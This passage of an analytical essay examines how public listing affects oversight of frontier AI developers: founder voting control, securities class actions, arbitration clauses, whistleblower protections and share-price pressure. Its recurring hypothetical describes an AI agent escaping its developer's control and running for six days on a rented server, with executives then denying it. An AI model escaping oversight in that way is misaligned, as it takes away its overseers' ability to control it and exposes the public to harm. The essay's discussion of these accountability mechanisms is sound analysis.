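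Critics reply that the arrangement requires the public to trust seven people indefinitely. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepted that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits, but objected that it concentrates decisions about safety and access in a small group. Mowshowitz read the filing as letting the founders, with the employees' support, overrule the trust as well. If so, the founders are also less constrained by the trust, the one body designed to restrain them. SOC Investment Group, which had warned investors about SpaceX, also urged caution about Anthropic's offering in a letter published on 10 November. It had earlier asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale.

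Both sides are describing founders' power to ignore shareholders, whether to delay a profitable model or to release a dangerous one. The public gains from this power only if the founders are more cautious than the shareholders. Anthropic's founders started the company partly out of concern about safety, which is a reason to think they are more cautious. That reason will be weaker in ten years, when some of the seven founders may have left and the others may have changed their minds.

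### How much voice a listing adds

Anthropic's existing shareholders lost influence when it went public. Its leaders had never had extra votes, according to The Information, so investors with voting shares had counted for more. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic needed these investors' approval to give seven co-founders voting control, and asked for it in September. Private investors therefore voted on who would control the company before the public received shares.

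The listing gave everyone else a vote they hadn't had before. The vote is useful mainly because its result is public. If 70% of outside shareholders backed a report on containment failures, the founders could still reject it, but employees, customers and legislators would know that the company's investors were worried. OpenAI's investors could be just as worried without anyone outside the company finding out.

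Under founder control, a shareholder proposal mostly serves to produce a public count of outside opinion. That count requires someone to be able to put the question to a vote, so losing Rule 14a-8 would hurt shareholders at Anthropic and SpaceX more than the advisory status of proposals suggests. They could still vote against directors, but those votes don't show whether the objection was about safety, pay or the share price.

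If OpenAI lists in 2027, it will also have to choose whether to sell shares whose votes could change who runs the company, which neither SpaceX nor Anthropic was willing to do. Without such votes, a listing would not give shareholders a real say. OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints its directors, and if the nonprofit keeps that power, public shareholders may have no more control over the board than Anthropic's shareholders do.

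## Lawsuits and protection for whistleblowers

A founder with most of the votes can defeat any shareholder proposal, but those votes don't decide lawsuits. Shareholders can sue a company that misled them or directors who ignored a danger, and they can ask a court to make a company open its records. A listing makes it much easier to sue over misleading statements, but shareholders of private companies can also sue directors and demand records.

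### Claims over a false prospectus

The strictest rule, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, applies to public offerings. It lets investors sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a material fact. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they read the document. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, though its directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

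People who bought on the exchange can also sue if they can trace their shares to the offering. Tracing becomes difficult once employees and early investors sell older shares in the same market. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to relax the requirement.

Investors can claim roughly the difference between the offer price and the price after a fall. Anthropic sold about 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83. If a serious falsehood came to light and the price fell to $63, investors could claim up to $22.5 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had other causes.

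A private funding round has no registration statement, so Section 11 doesn't apply. OpenAI's March 2026 round was larger than Anthropic's public offering but carried no Section 11 liability. The seven companies that bought Anthropic shares privately presumably can't sue under it either.

### Class actions over misleading statements

Fraud law covers private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 bans fraud in buying or selling any security, so it applies to OpenAI's shares as fully as to Anthropic's. An investor who sues under it has to prove that:

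- the company made a false or misleading statement about something material
- it knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it
- the investor bought or sold shares in reliance on the statement
- the investor lost money as a result.

Investors can prove they relied on a false statement much more easily when the company is listed. In 1988, the Supreme Court accepted that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements about the company, so courts can presume that anyone who paid that price relied on those statements. Thousands of investors can then sue as a class, including people who never heard the statement. A private company's shares have no such price, so each investor has to show that the false statement affected their own decision.

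A case against Alphabet resembles one an AI developer might face. In March 2018, Google found a bug that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October, and shareholders sued. A federal appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million, less than two days of its 2023 profit.

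A developer could be sued for misleading investors if its annual report warned that an AI agent might escape when one already had. But it could usually avoid such a claim by saying nothing specific. Courts tend to dismiss suits over vague statements such as "safety is our priority", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements.

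Shareholders also need strong evidence of intent before they can demand a company's documents. They often depend on a journalist, a regulator or an employee for that evidence.

### Suits against directors who ignored a risk

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually to make its directors pay for a loss they caused. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. The shareholder must show that they made no real effort to set up a system for hearing about serious risks, or that they knowingly ignored its warnings. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case.

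The case that made Caremark claims useful for safety involved Blue Bell, a private company whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed in 2019 because the board appeared to have no regular process for discussing food safety, even though ice cream was the company's only product. By the same reasoning, a court might expect the board of a company that sells only AI models to have a regular process for finding out if a model escapes.

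Derivative suits can also change how a company handles safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. In a settlement reached years after the crashes, insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an official to hear employees' concerns.

A shareholder normally needs only one share to bring a derivative suit in Delaware, although suits to enforce a benefit corporation's public purpose have a separate ownership test. The shareholder must have owned the share when the failure happened and must usually show that at least half the board couldn't decide fairly whether the company should sue. The company must also have suffered a loss, and a near miss may not have caused one.

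### Demands to inspect records

Shareholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect its records before deciding whether to sue. They must give a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, and some credible reason to suspect it, but they don't need to prove that it happened.

Inspecting a company's records is one of the few legal ways for an outsider to learn what its board knew about a safety incident. But in March 2025, Delaware limited most inspections to formal records such as board minutes, papers given to directors and annual accounts. An engineer's messages about an escaped agent would usually be excluded unless someone had given them to the board.

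The inspection right also applies to private companies, and it should be more useful there because shareholders have no public filings to read. But many start-ups ask employees to waive it when they accept shares. Employees are the shareholders most likely to have waived the right and also the most likely to need it, because large investors usually negotiate their own access to information.

### Why few private investors sue

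Theranos, which claimed it could run many tests on a few drops of blood, raised more than $700 million before journalists revealed that its technology didn't work as promised. The SEC charged it with fraud in 2018 even though it was a private company. One hedge fund that had invested about $96 million sued in 2016 and settled the next year. Rupert Murdoch, who had invested more than $100 million, sold his shares back for $1, reportedly to claim the loss on his taxes.

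Investors in private companies have several reasons not to sue. They may want to join the next funding round or keep a reputation for being friendly to founders. Their contracts may say that they relied only on specified written promises, which makes it hard to sue over a remark in an interview. Until recently, most investors in frontier developers had made a great deal of money, so they had no loss to claim.

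People who invest in a developer through a venture fund usually can't bring a Rule 10b-5 claim against the developer, because they haven't bought its shares themselves. If a teacher's pension fund has money in the venture fund, for example, neither the teacher nor the pension fund can usually bring a claim.

### Two developers that deny the same incident

Suppose a journalist asks the chief executives of the two imaginary developers whether a model has ever escaped. Both know about the agent that ran for six days on a rented server, but both reply that no model has ever operated outside the company's control. Four months later, an engineer tells a newspaper about the agent.

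| Suit | At the listed developer | At the private developer |
|---|---|---|
| False prospectus | Possible only if the company sold shares using a registration statement that repeated the denial | Not available |
| Misleading statement | Open to everyone who bought between the denial and the newspaper story, as a class | Open to the few investors who bought in that period, each proving reliance |
| Directors ignored a risk | Open to existing shareholders who can show bad faith and a loss to the company | The same |
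| Inspection of records | Open to any shareholder with a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing | The same, unless the shareholder waived the right |

Suppose the listed developer has a billion shares, and the price falls from $1,000 to $920 when the story appears. Investors who bought 60 million shares after the denial and still hold them have lost $4.8 billion. Large class actions usually settle for well under a tenth of the losses that investors' experts estimate, so the company might pay $300 million, some of it covered by insurers. That is much less than the $4 billion in sales it would have lost by delaying the next model.

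The threat of a class action therefore gives the company a good reason not to lie about the incident, but little reason to delay the model. If the chief executive had declined to comment, investors would have had little to sue over. The company also pays the settlement, so shareholders who did nothing wrong bear much of the cost, and people harmed by the next model receive none of the money.

Suppose one fund invested $2 billion in the private developer during the four months. If it asked about safety incidents and received the same denial in writing, it could have a stronger case than any public shareholder, because it could show exactly what it relied on. If it never asked, it would probably have no case. Even a fund with good evidence would struggle to prove a loss if other investors paid more for the shares in the next round.

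### The SEC's change of policy on arbitration

Arbitration is a private process in which an arbitrator replaces the judge and jury, usually for one claimant at a time. Until 2025, the SEC kept mandatory arbitration clauses out of American IPOs. A company needs the SEC's staff to make its registration effective on the day it wants to sell shares, and Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025) explains that the staff had an unwritten policy of refusing if the company's documents required shareholders to arbitrate.

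The SEC dropped that policy on 17 September 2025. Its *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) argues that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 favours enforcing arbitration agreements and that Congress never clearly exempted investors' claims. The SEC read Supreme Court decisions as meaning that this holds even if some claims are too small to be worth arbitrating alone. It took no position on whether any particular clause is enforceable or whether states can ban such clauses. It also said its reasoning covers companies that add a clause after listing, so a shareholder who buys with a right to sue in court could later lose it.

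Delaware might not allow mandatory arbitration clauses. Since August 2025, a Delaware company that restricts where shareholders can bring certain claims has had to let them use at least one court in the state. HSF Kramer (2025), a law firm, concluded that this effectively rules out mandatory arbitration. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, disagreed because the statute never mentions arbitration and Delaware's courts already let companies choose which court hears federal securities claims. HSF Kramer's reading seems closer to the text, since an arbitrator isn't a court. But even if it is right, companies could argue that federal arbitration law overrides Delaware's.

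### SpaceX's ban on class actions

SpaceX, which moved its incorporation to Texas, is the first major company to list with such a clause. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* sets out how it works:

1. SpaceX's bylaws send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court.
2. Only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which include Rule 10b-5 fraud claims, so the Business Court has to turn them away.
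3. Those claims then go to arbitration.

Claims over the prospectus and claims under state law stay in the Business Court. Shareholders also give up jury trials, class actions and the right to combine their cases. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the class-action ban and the choice of court may matter more in practice than arbitration itself. In the hypothetical case, someone who bought ten shares would have lost $800. No one would hire lawyers and a financial expert to recover only that amount, although the combined losses on 60 million shares would easily justify the expense.

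SpaceX also limits derivative suits to holders of roughly 3% of the company, a stake that would have cost about $53 billion at the IPO valuation. Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* quotes pension fund officials who thought that probably "only Mr. Musk himself" could meet the requirement. Musk controls the board, so he is unlikely to sue it.

Investor and consumer groups called the provisions "dangerous and unprecedented", according to IR Impact's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the clause binds large pension funds and hedge funds as well as small investors. It also quoted a letter objecting that the clause eliminates "the lawsuit structure essential to remedying widespread harms". SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that the provisions might raise shareholders'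 costs and discourage claims against the company and its directors.

Lawyers expect a court challenge. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* called the framework untested and reported that it could leave SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations. No court appears to have ruled on it yet. The class-action ban looks most vulnerable for claims that stay in the Business Court, because the federal arbitration law can't support it there.

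Defenders of arbitration can fairly argue that class actions mostly move money between groups of shareholders, with lawyers taking a share. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, presented the new policy as a way to encourage more companies to go public, which would at least bring more of them under the disclosure rules. The policy seems to have had little effect so far. More than 330 companies listed in the following year, and only SpaceX adopted an arbitration clause, according to an opinion article in Chief Investment Officer, *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*.

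The SEC can still sue SpaceX for fraud, but it recovers much less for investors than class actions do. In 2024, class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion and SEC enforcement returned $345 million, according to figures in Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. Labaton is a law firm that brings class actions, so it has an interest in the comparison.

Before Anthropic listed, the head of stewardship at New York State's pension fund urged it and OpenAI not to incorporate in Texas, as SpaceX had, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Anthropic listed as a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law bars its charter from closing the state's courts to shareholder suits over directors' duties. Its shareholders can therefore bring a Caremark claim with one share, while SpaceX's would need billions of dollars of stock.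 A shareholder in a private Delaware company is also better placed to bring such a claim than one in SpaceX.

### How whistleblower law treats the two kinds of company

Employees often know about a safety problem long before shareholders do. Whether the law protects them for reporting it depends on what they report, whom they tell and, in one important case, whether their employer is publicly listed.

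The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, bars companies that must file reports with the SEC from punishing employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Employees who are punished can complain to the Labor Department and seek their job back with lost pay. They must prove that their report contributed to the company's decision, but not that the company meant to retaliate.

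Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. OpenAI's employees don't have it, because the company's confidential draft prospectus doesn't make it subject to SEC reporting. The act would also cover a private company with enough shareholders to require SEC registration, but that is unlikely because employee shareholders aren't counted.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies too. Under it, whistleblowers receive between 10% and 30% of the penalties when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million, and employees who suffer retaliation are entitled to double their lost pay. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court limited the Act's protection against retaliation to people who had already reported to the SEC. Neither federal law therefore protects an employee of a private developer who complains only to a manager.

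Both laws also concern investors more than public safety. At the listed developer, Sarbanes-Oxley might not protect an engineer who told a manager "the agent escaped and we should delay the model", but it would probably protect one who said "we are misleading our shareholders about the agent". At the private developer, the engineer would have to take the second complaint to the SEC before being protected.

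California's SB 53 fills part of this gap whether or not a developer is publicly listed. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's safety rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass reports to their directors.

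The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The engineer who found the agent on the rented server could argue that it might have led to harm on that scale, but a salesperson who overheard the story would not have the same protection.

### OpenAI's employee agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released most former employees from those terms.

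Whistleblowers then complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements more broadly. In a letter that became public in July, they alleged that the company had made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards and get its permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

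The complaint relied on an SEC rule against impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation. That rule already applied to private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's private status therefore did not exempt it from the rule, although no SEC penalty against it over the agreements appears to be public.

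The press and former employees brought about the change while the company was private. A listing might have exposed the terms sooner, because more regulators and lawyers read a listed company's documents, though ordinary employees' exit agreements don't normally appear in SEC filings.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three published a letter on 8 October denying misconduct. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, and warned that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

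OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust, said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave few details. Chan (2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

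These accounts don't necessarily conflict on the facts. The researchers could have shared something OpenAI's policies forbade while believing safety required it, and OpenAI could have enforced a real policy more harshly because the information was embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what the three shared and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

A public listing would probably have changed little for the OpenAI researchers. Sarbanes-Oxley would have covered them, and they might have argued that METR was an investigator working for the company, since the act covers reports to such investigators. But it would have protected them only if they were reporting suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules, and neither side has publicly described the conversations that way. California's law wouldn't clearly have protected them either, because it doesn't include outside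 evaluators among the people to whom employees can report.

Listed and private developers have the same gap in protection. Evaluators such as METR depend on employees speaking to them frankly, but no whistleblower law clearly protects employees who do. Anthropic's employees have had Sarbanes-Oxley protection since November, but an engineer there who gave METR more information than the company allowed would have much the same difficulty as one without that protection.

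## Share price as a check and as a pressure

A listed company's share price can fall within minutes of bad news, while a lawsuit over a safety failure can take years. Economists call the pressure that share prices put on managers "market discipline". A private developer seems to escape this pressure because its shares have no public price, but how much it escapes depends on whether investors value companies less for being unsafe or only for making less money.

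### How a share price affects managers

If a listed company's shares drop 10% after an incident becomes public, directors, employees and customers learn that investors think the incident is serious. They can see the drop even if founders with most of the votes ignore it.

The share price also affects pay. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, so a $10 fall costs each of them $2.4 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away most of that wealth, so a fall may matter more to employees who plan to buy a house with their shares. When its share price falls, a company also has to grant more shares to keep its researchers.

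A lower share price also makes raising money more expensive, but that matters only when the company needs to raise some. After its listing, Anthropic can probably get through a bad year without raising more.

Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, so they have a reason to look for bad news about a company, and also to exaggerate it. In September 2020, the short seller Hindenburg Research reported that Nikola, a listed truck maker, had filmed a truck rolling downhill to make it look as if it could drive under its own power. Nikola's founder resigned as chairman within two weeks. Nobody could short Theranos, which was private, and its false claims about blood tests went unexposed for years.

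Activist investors and takeover bidders buy shares in a struggling company and try to replace its managers. They need votes to do it, so a controlling founder can block them.

| Route | Listed, no controlling founder | Listed, founder control | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A new price every trading day | The same | An occasional price that the company helps to set |
| Pay | Immediate | Immediate | Delayed until the next funding round or share sale |
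| Raising money | Whenever the company sells shares | The same | At each funding round |
| Short sellers | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Activists and takeovers | Yes | Blocked by the founder's votes | Usually blocked by the board or large holders |

Founder control therefore removes the threat of losing the company but leaves most of the financial pressure. Private developers also face financial pressure, but intermittently.

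### When delaying a model should raise the price

Suppose the imaginary listed developer has a billion shares at $1,000 each, making it worth $1 trillion. Delaying the next model costs at most $4 billion, or 0.4% of the company's value. If investors think the delay will also make a ruinous accident less likely, they should weigh the two:

Change in value ≈ (fall in the chance of an accident × what the accident would cost the company) − cost of the delay

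If the accident would destroy the company, the delay pays for itself once it cuts its chance by 0.4 percentage points. If the accident would cost the company only $50 billion, because most of the harm would fall on other people, the delay would have to cut the chance by 8 points. Even purely self-interested investors can therefore reward caution, but only for accidents that would badly hurt the company.

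Investors also have to know about the danger. An honest explanation for the delay would reveal the agent's escape, and that news might lower the share price even if investors approved of the delay, so managers have another reason not to disclose the escape.

Share prices react strongly to accidents that have already happened. BP lost more than half its market value in about two months after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Before the explosion, investors had little idea how badly BP was managing the well. A fall in share price after an AI accident is not much use if the accident cannot be undone.

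### How Anthropic's shares reacted to a safety delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's seventh day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave investors something close to a test by announcing that the company would wait at least six weeks before starting to train its next model. Pretraining, the first stage, would begin in January instead of November while the company improved the model's alignment and made its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work.

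Amodei also called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. The share price rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If shareholders punished caution, one would expect the price to have fallen. At the share count implied by the IPO valuation, the rise added more than $260 billion to the company's value.

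Researchers usually study such a reaction by subtracting the whole market's move that day. The S&P 500 rose 0.6%, which leaves about 15 points to explain. But Anthropic's shares had already been moving sharply for other reasons. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported an 11% rise on the previous trading day. A week earlier, the shares had been down 4% on an afternoon when most AI shares soared because Jensen Huang was returning as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Moadel's *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (2026) listed Anthropic's governance and the number of shares that insiders would soon be free to sell among the risks to the price.

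Investors had other good news on 30 November. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) linked the rise to rumours that November revenue had beaten expectations. Chip shares were rallying too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) noted that the timing doesn't establish that Amodei's proposals caused Anthropic's rise.

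The delay was also easy for shareholders to accept. Anthropic didn't withdraw a product or hold back a finished model, so it lost no sales that quarter. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, so investors learned nothing alarming from it. But he called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay might have lowered the share price by 2% while other news raised it by 18%, and nobody could separate the two effects. Still, investors are unlikely to have seen the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's managers have at least learned that they can announce a short delay without the share price crashing.

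### Safety news compared with business news

Business news regularly moves AI shares by as much. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) and *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), both from the first week of December, give several examples, which the table lists alongside Anthropic's.

| Date (2026) | Company | News | Shares | S&P 500 |
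|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November | Anthropic | Huang returns to Nvidia | −4% (afternoon) | About +4% |
| 27 November | Anthropic | Last trading day before the safety announcement | +11.0% | +1.6% |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Safety delay and call for regulation | +15.9% | +0.6% |
| 1 December | Cerebras, a chipmaker | Partnership with Nvidia | +17.3% | +0.8% |
| 1 December | Rubrik, a security software company | Disappointing forecast | More than −13% | +0.8% |
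| 4 December | Nvidia | Report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts | −7.8% | −1.5% |

Nvidia's share price fell a day after senators questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of its chips, so the missed filing deadline may not explain the whole drop. But a private company wouldn't have had that deadline at all.

Clear cases of investors punishing a developer for endangering the public are much harder to find. Alphabet's shares fell about 8% in February 2023 after its Bard chatbot gave a wrong answer in an advertisement, but the error endangered nobody, and investors were worried that Google was losing to Microsoft. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Anthropic sold its shares that same day at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and they opened the next morning at $111.50,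 according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Investors may have thought the scientists were wrong, or that they were right but the danger wouldn't affect profits.

A later episode looks a little more like a response to risk. At the end of November, rumours spread that Anthropic had found ways to use AI to break encryption. On 3 December, US agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, and Anthropic's shares reached a record of $123.18 during the day (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)). Relief might explain some of the rise, but so might the rally that was already a week old.

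SpaceX's fall after its listing had little to do with safety either. The shares rose from the offer price of $135 to a peak of $225 within four days, then fell to about $133 by 16 July. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026) blamed fading publicity and doubts about profits. Only about 5% of the company's shares were trading, so a burst of enthusiasm had pushed the price up sharply. The shares dropped even after SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 and index funds had to buy them. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) added worries about $25 billion of new debt. Neither explanation included the behaviour of xAI's Grok.

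Private investors seem no more sensitive than public shareholders to harm caused by a company's AI. In early January 2026, regulators in several countries were demanding answers because xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real women and children. That same week, xAI, which was still private, announced that it had raised $20 billion.

### The prices a private developer has

A private developer's main price comes from its funding rounds. OpenAI's March 2026 round valued it at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it, and news reports have used both figures since. Reporters were still quoting the March price in late June. OpenAI's official valuation hadn't changed in those three months, although its prospects must have, whereas Anthropic's share price now moves in an ordinary fortnight.

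The headline valuation can also overstate what the company is worth. It is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, but new investors often get extra protection, such as being paid first if the company fails. Older shares without that protection are worth less. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) studied 135 American private companies with valuations above $1 billion and estimated that the headline figures exceeded their true value by 48% on average.

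Sales of existing shares between funding rounds, in tender offers or through brokers, give a more recent price, but the company usually has to approve the buyer. In August 2025, OpenAI warned that shares sold without its written consent would have no economic value for the buyer. An investor who publicly criticised a developer's safety record would have little reason to expect approval.

Investors also have no practical way to short a private developer's shares. Those who think the company is overvalued stay out, so the price reflects the views of the most optimistic investors. A few large trades a year, between people the company has chosen, are a poor guide to what outsiders would think of an AI agent escaping the developer's control, even if they had heard about it.

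Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, partly fill this gap because anyone can bet on a pessimistic outcome. Before Anthropic listed, its revenue for July to September came out at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous three months but growing more slowly than before. Mowshowitz estimated from the betting that the news lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. Constantin reported that informal "grey market" trading also pointed to a first-day gain of 27%. The shares opened 34% up and closed 17% up. So outsiders can produce a reasonable price for a private company when a listing is near and will settle the bets. But companies don't pay employees or raise money with prediction-market contracts, so the prices can inform managers without costing them anything.

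Investors can also trade the shares of companies that depend on a private developer. On 4 December, reports said that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target. OpenAI had no public share price, but shares in Oracle, which builds data centres for it, fell to their lowest in more than three years. Shares in the cloud company CoreWeave and several chipmakers also fell sharply. Such falls can hurt OpenAI indirectly, because a supplier whose share price has dropped may find it harder to pay for new data centres.

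Large investors such as Amazon and Google had little reason to question Anthropic's price while the company was private. According to Augment, roughly half of their recent AI profit gains came from raising the recorded value of their Anthropic stakes.

### How SpaceX's fall helped to keep OpenAI private

The public market affected OpenAI most visibly in June 2026. OpenAI had hired banks and lawyers for a listing that autumn, but SpaceX's shares began to slide. They closed at $153 on 25 June, down from a high of $202 a week earlier, according to the business news site Quartz.

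OpenAI's advisers cited that slide and volatile technology shares as reasons for caution. They gave Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less, and he called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, a summary of New York Times reporting. The article also mentioned OpenAI's losses and ChatGPT's stalled user numbers, so SpaceX was not the only factor.

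This was a kind of market discipline. Investors who had never owned OpenAI shares influenced when it would list by lowering the price of a company they could trade. But they were judging what AI companies were worth, without considering safety. The delay also kept OpenAI outside the disclosure rules for longer. If falling prices discourage listings, public markets will have the least influence over frontier developers when investors doubt them most.

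The reported delay sent shares in SoftBank, a listed investor that had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, down by around 13% in a day. One strategist explained that a listing would have put a transparent market price on a large part of what SoftBank owned. SoftBank also had to repay a $40 billion loan by March 2027, which it had taken out to fund its investment in OpenAI. An investor in that position wants OpenAI's value to rise soon. A private developer can therefore face the stock market's pressure for quick returns through its shareholders.

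### Whether a listing makes managers short-sighted

Altman's case for waiting assumes that public shareholders would push OpenAI towards quick profits. In a survey of 401 financial executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Like such spending, safety testing is easy to cut because nobody outside the company notices straight away.

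Workplace injuries offer some evidence that this can hurt people. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates were roughly 10% higher at listed companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. This is probably because managers close to a target raised workloads and trimmed spending. An AI developer $1 billion short of its forecast might similarly shorten the testing of a model.

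Unlike either of those studies, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using accounts from 2001 to 2011. They assumed that private owners face less pressure over short-term results. The private companies invested nearly 7% of their assets a year, and the listed ones less than 4%. Private companies' investment also responded several times more strongly when their opportunities improved. The gap was concentrated in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if managers of listed companies were holding back investment to protect the share price.

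Other researchers have found the opposite. Gilje and Taillard (2016) examined about 75,000 natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less than listed ones to new opportunities. When drilling became expensive, private owners often sold the projects to listed companies, which could raise the money. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) used American tax returns and found that listed companies invested more overall, especially in research. Asker and colleagues measured investment mainly in physical assets, so they could have missed much of this investment.

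Bernstein (2015) tried to isolate the effect of listing on innovation by studying about 1,800 companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, roughly 320 of which later withdrew. Simply comparing companies that listed with companies that didn't would be misleading, because stronger companies may be more likely to list. He therefore used the fact that companies were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index fell in the two months after they filed. Such falls have little to do with any one company's research, so he could treat them as a nearly random influence on which companies listed.

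After listing, companies produced about as many patents as before, but other inventors cited those patents around 40% less than they would have otherwise. Skilled inventors left, and the ones who stayed did less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers who feel secure worry less about what investors think.

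OpenAI's decision in June looks like the withdrawals Bernstein studied, since the company filed and then held back partly because the market fell. But the companies in his study were far smaller, and a falling market might have done more to those that withdrew than keep them private, for instance by making private funding scarcer. Patent citations are also a doubtful guide to AI research, because developers keep much of their best work secret.

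### Racing without a listing

The private companies in Asker and colleagues' data mostly belonged to a few owners who could be patient, but OpenAI depends on investors who expect it to grow very fast. In December 2025, while private, it declared a "code red" after Google released a strong model. Staff put other projects aside and spent eight weeks catching up. Altman expected to do this "once, maybe twice a year, for a long time" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*). A listing could add quarterly forecasts to that pressure, but competition would be fierce with or without one.

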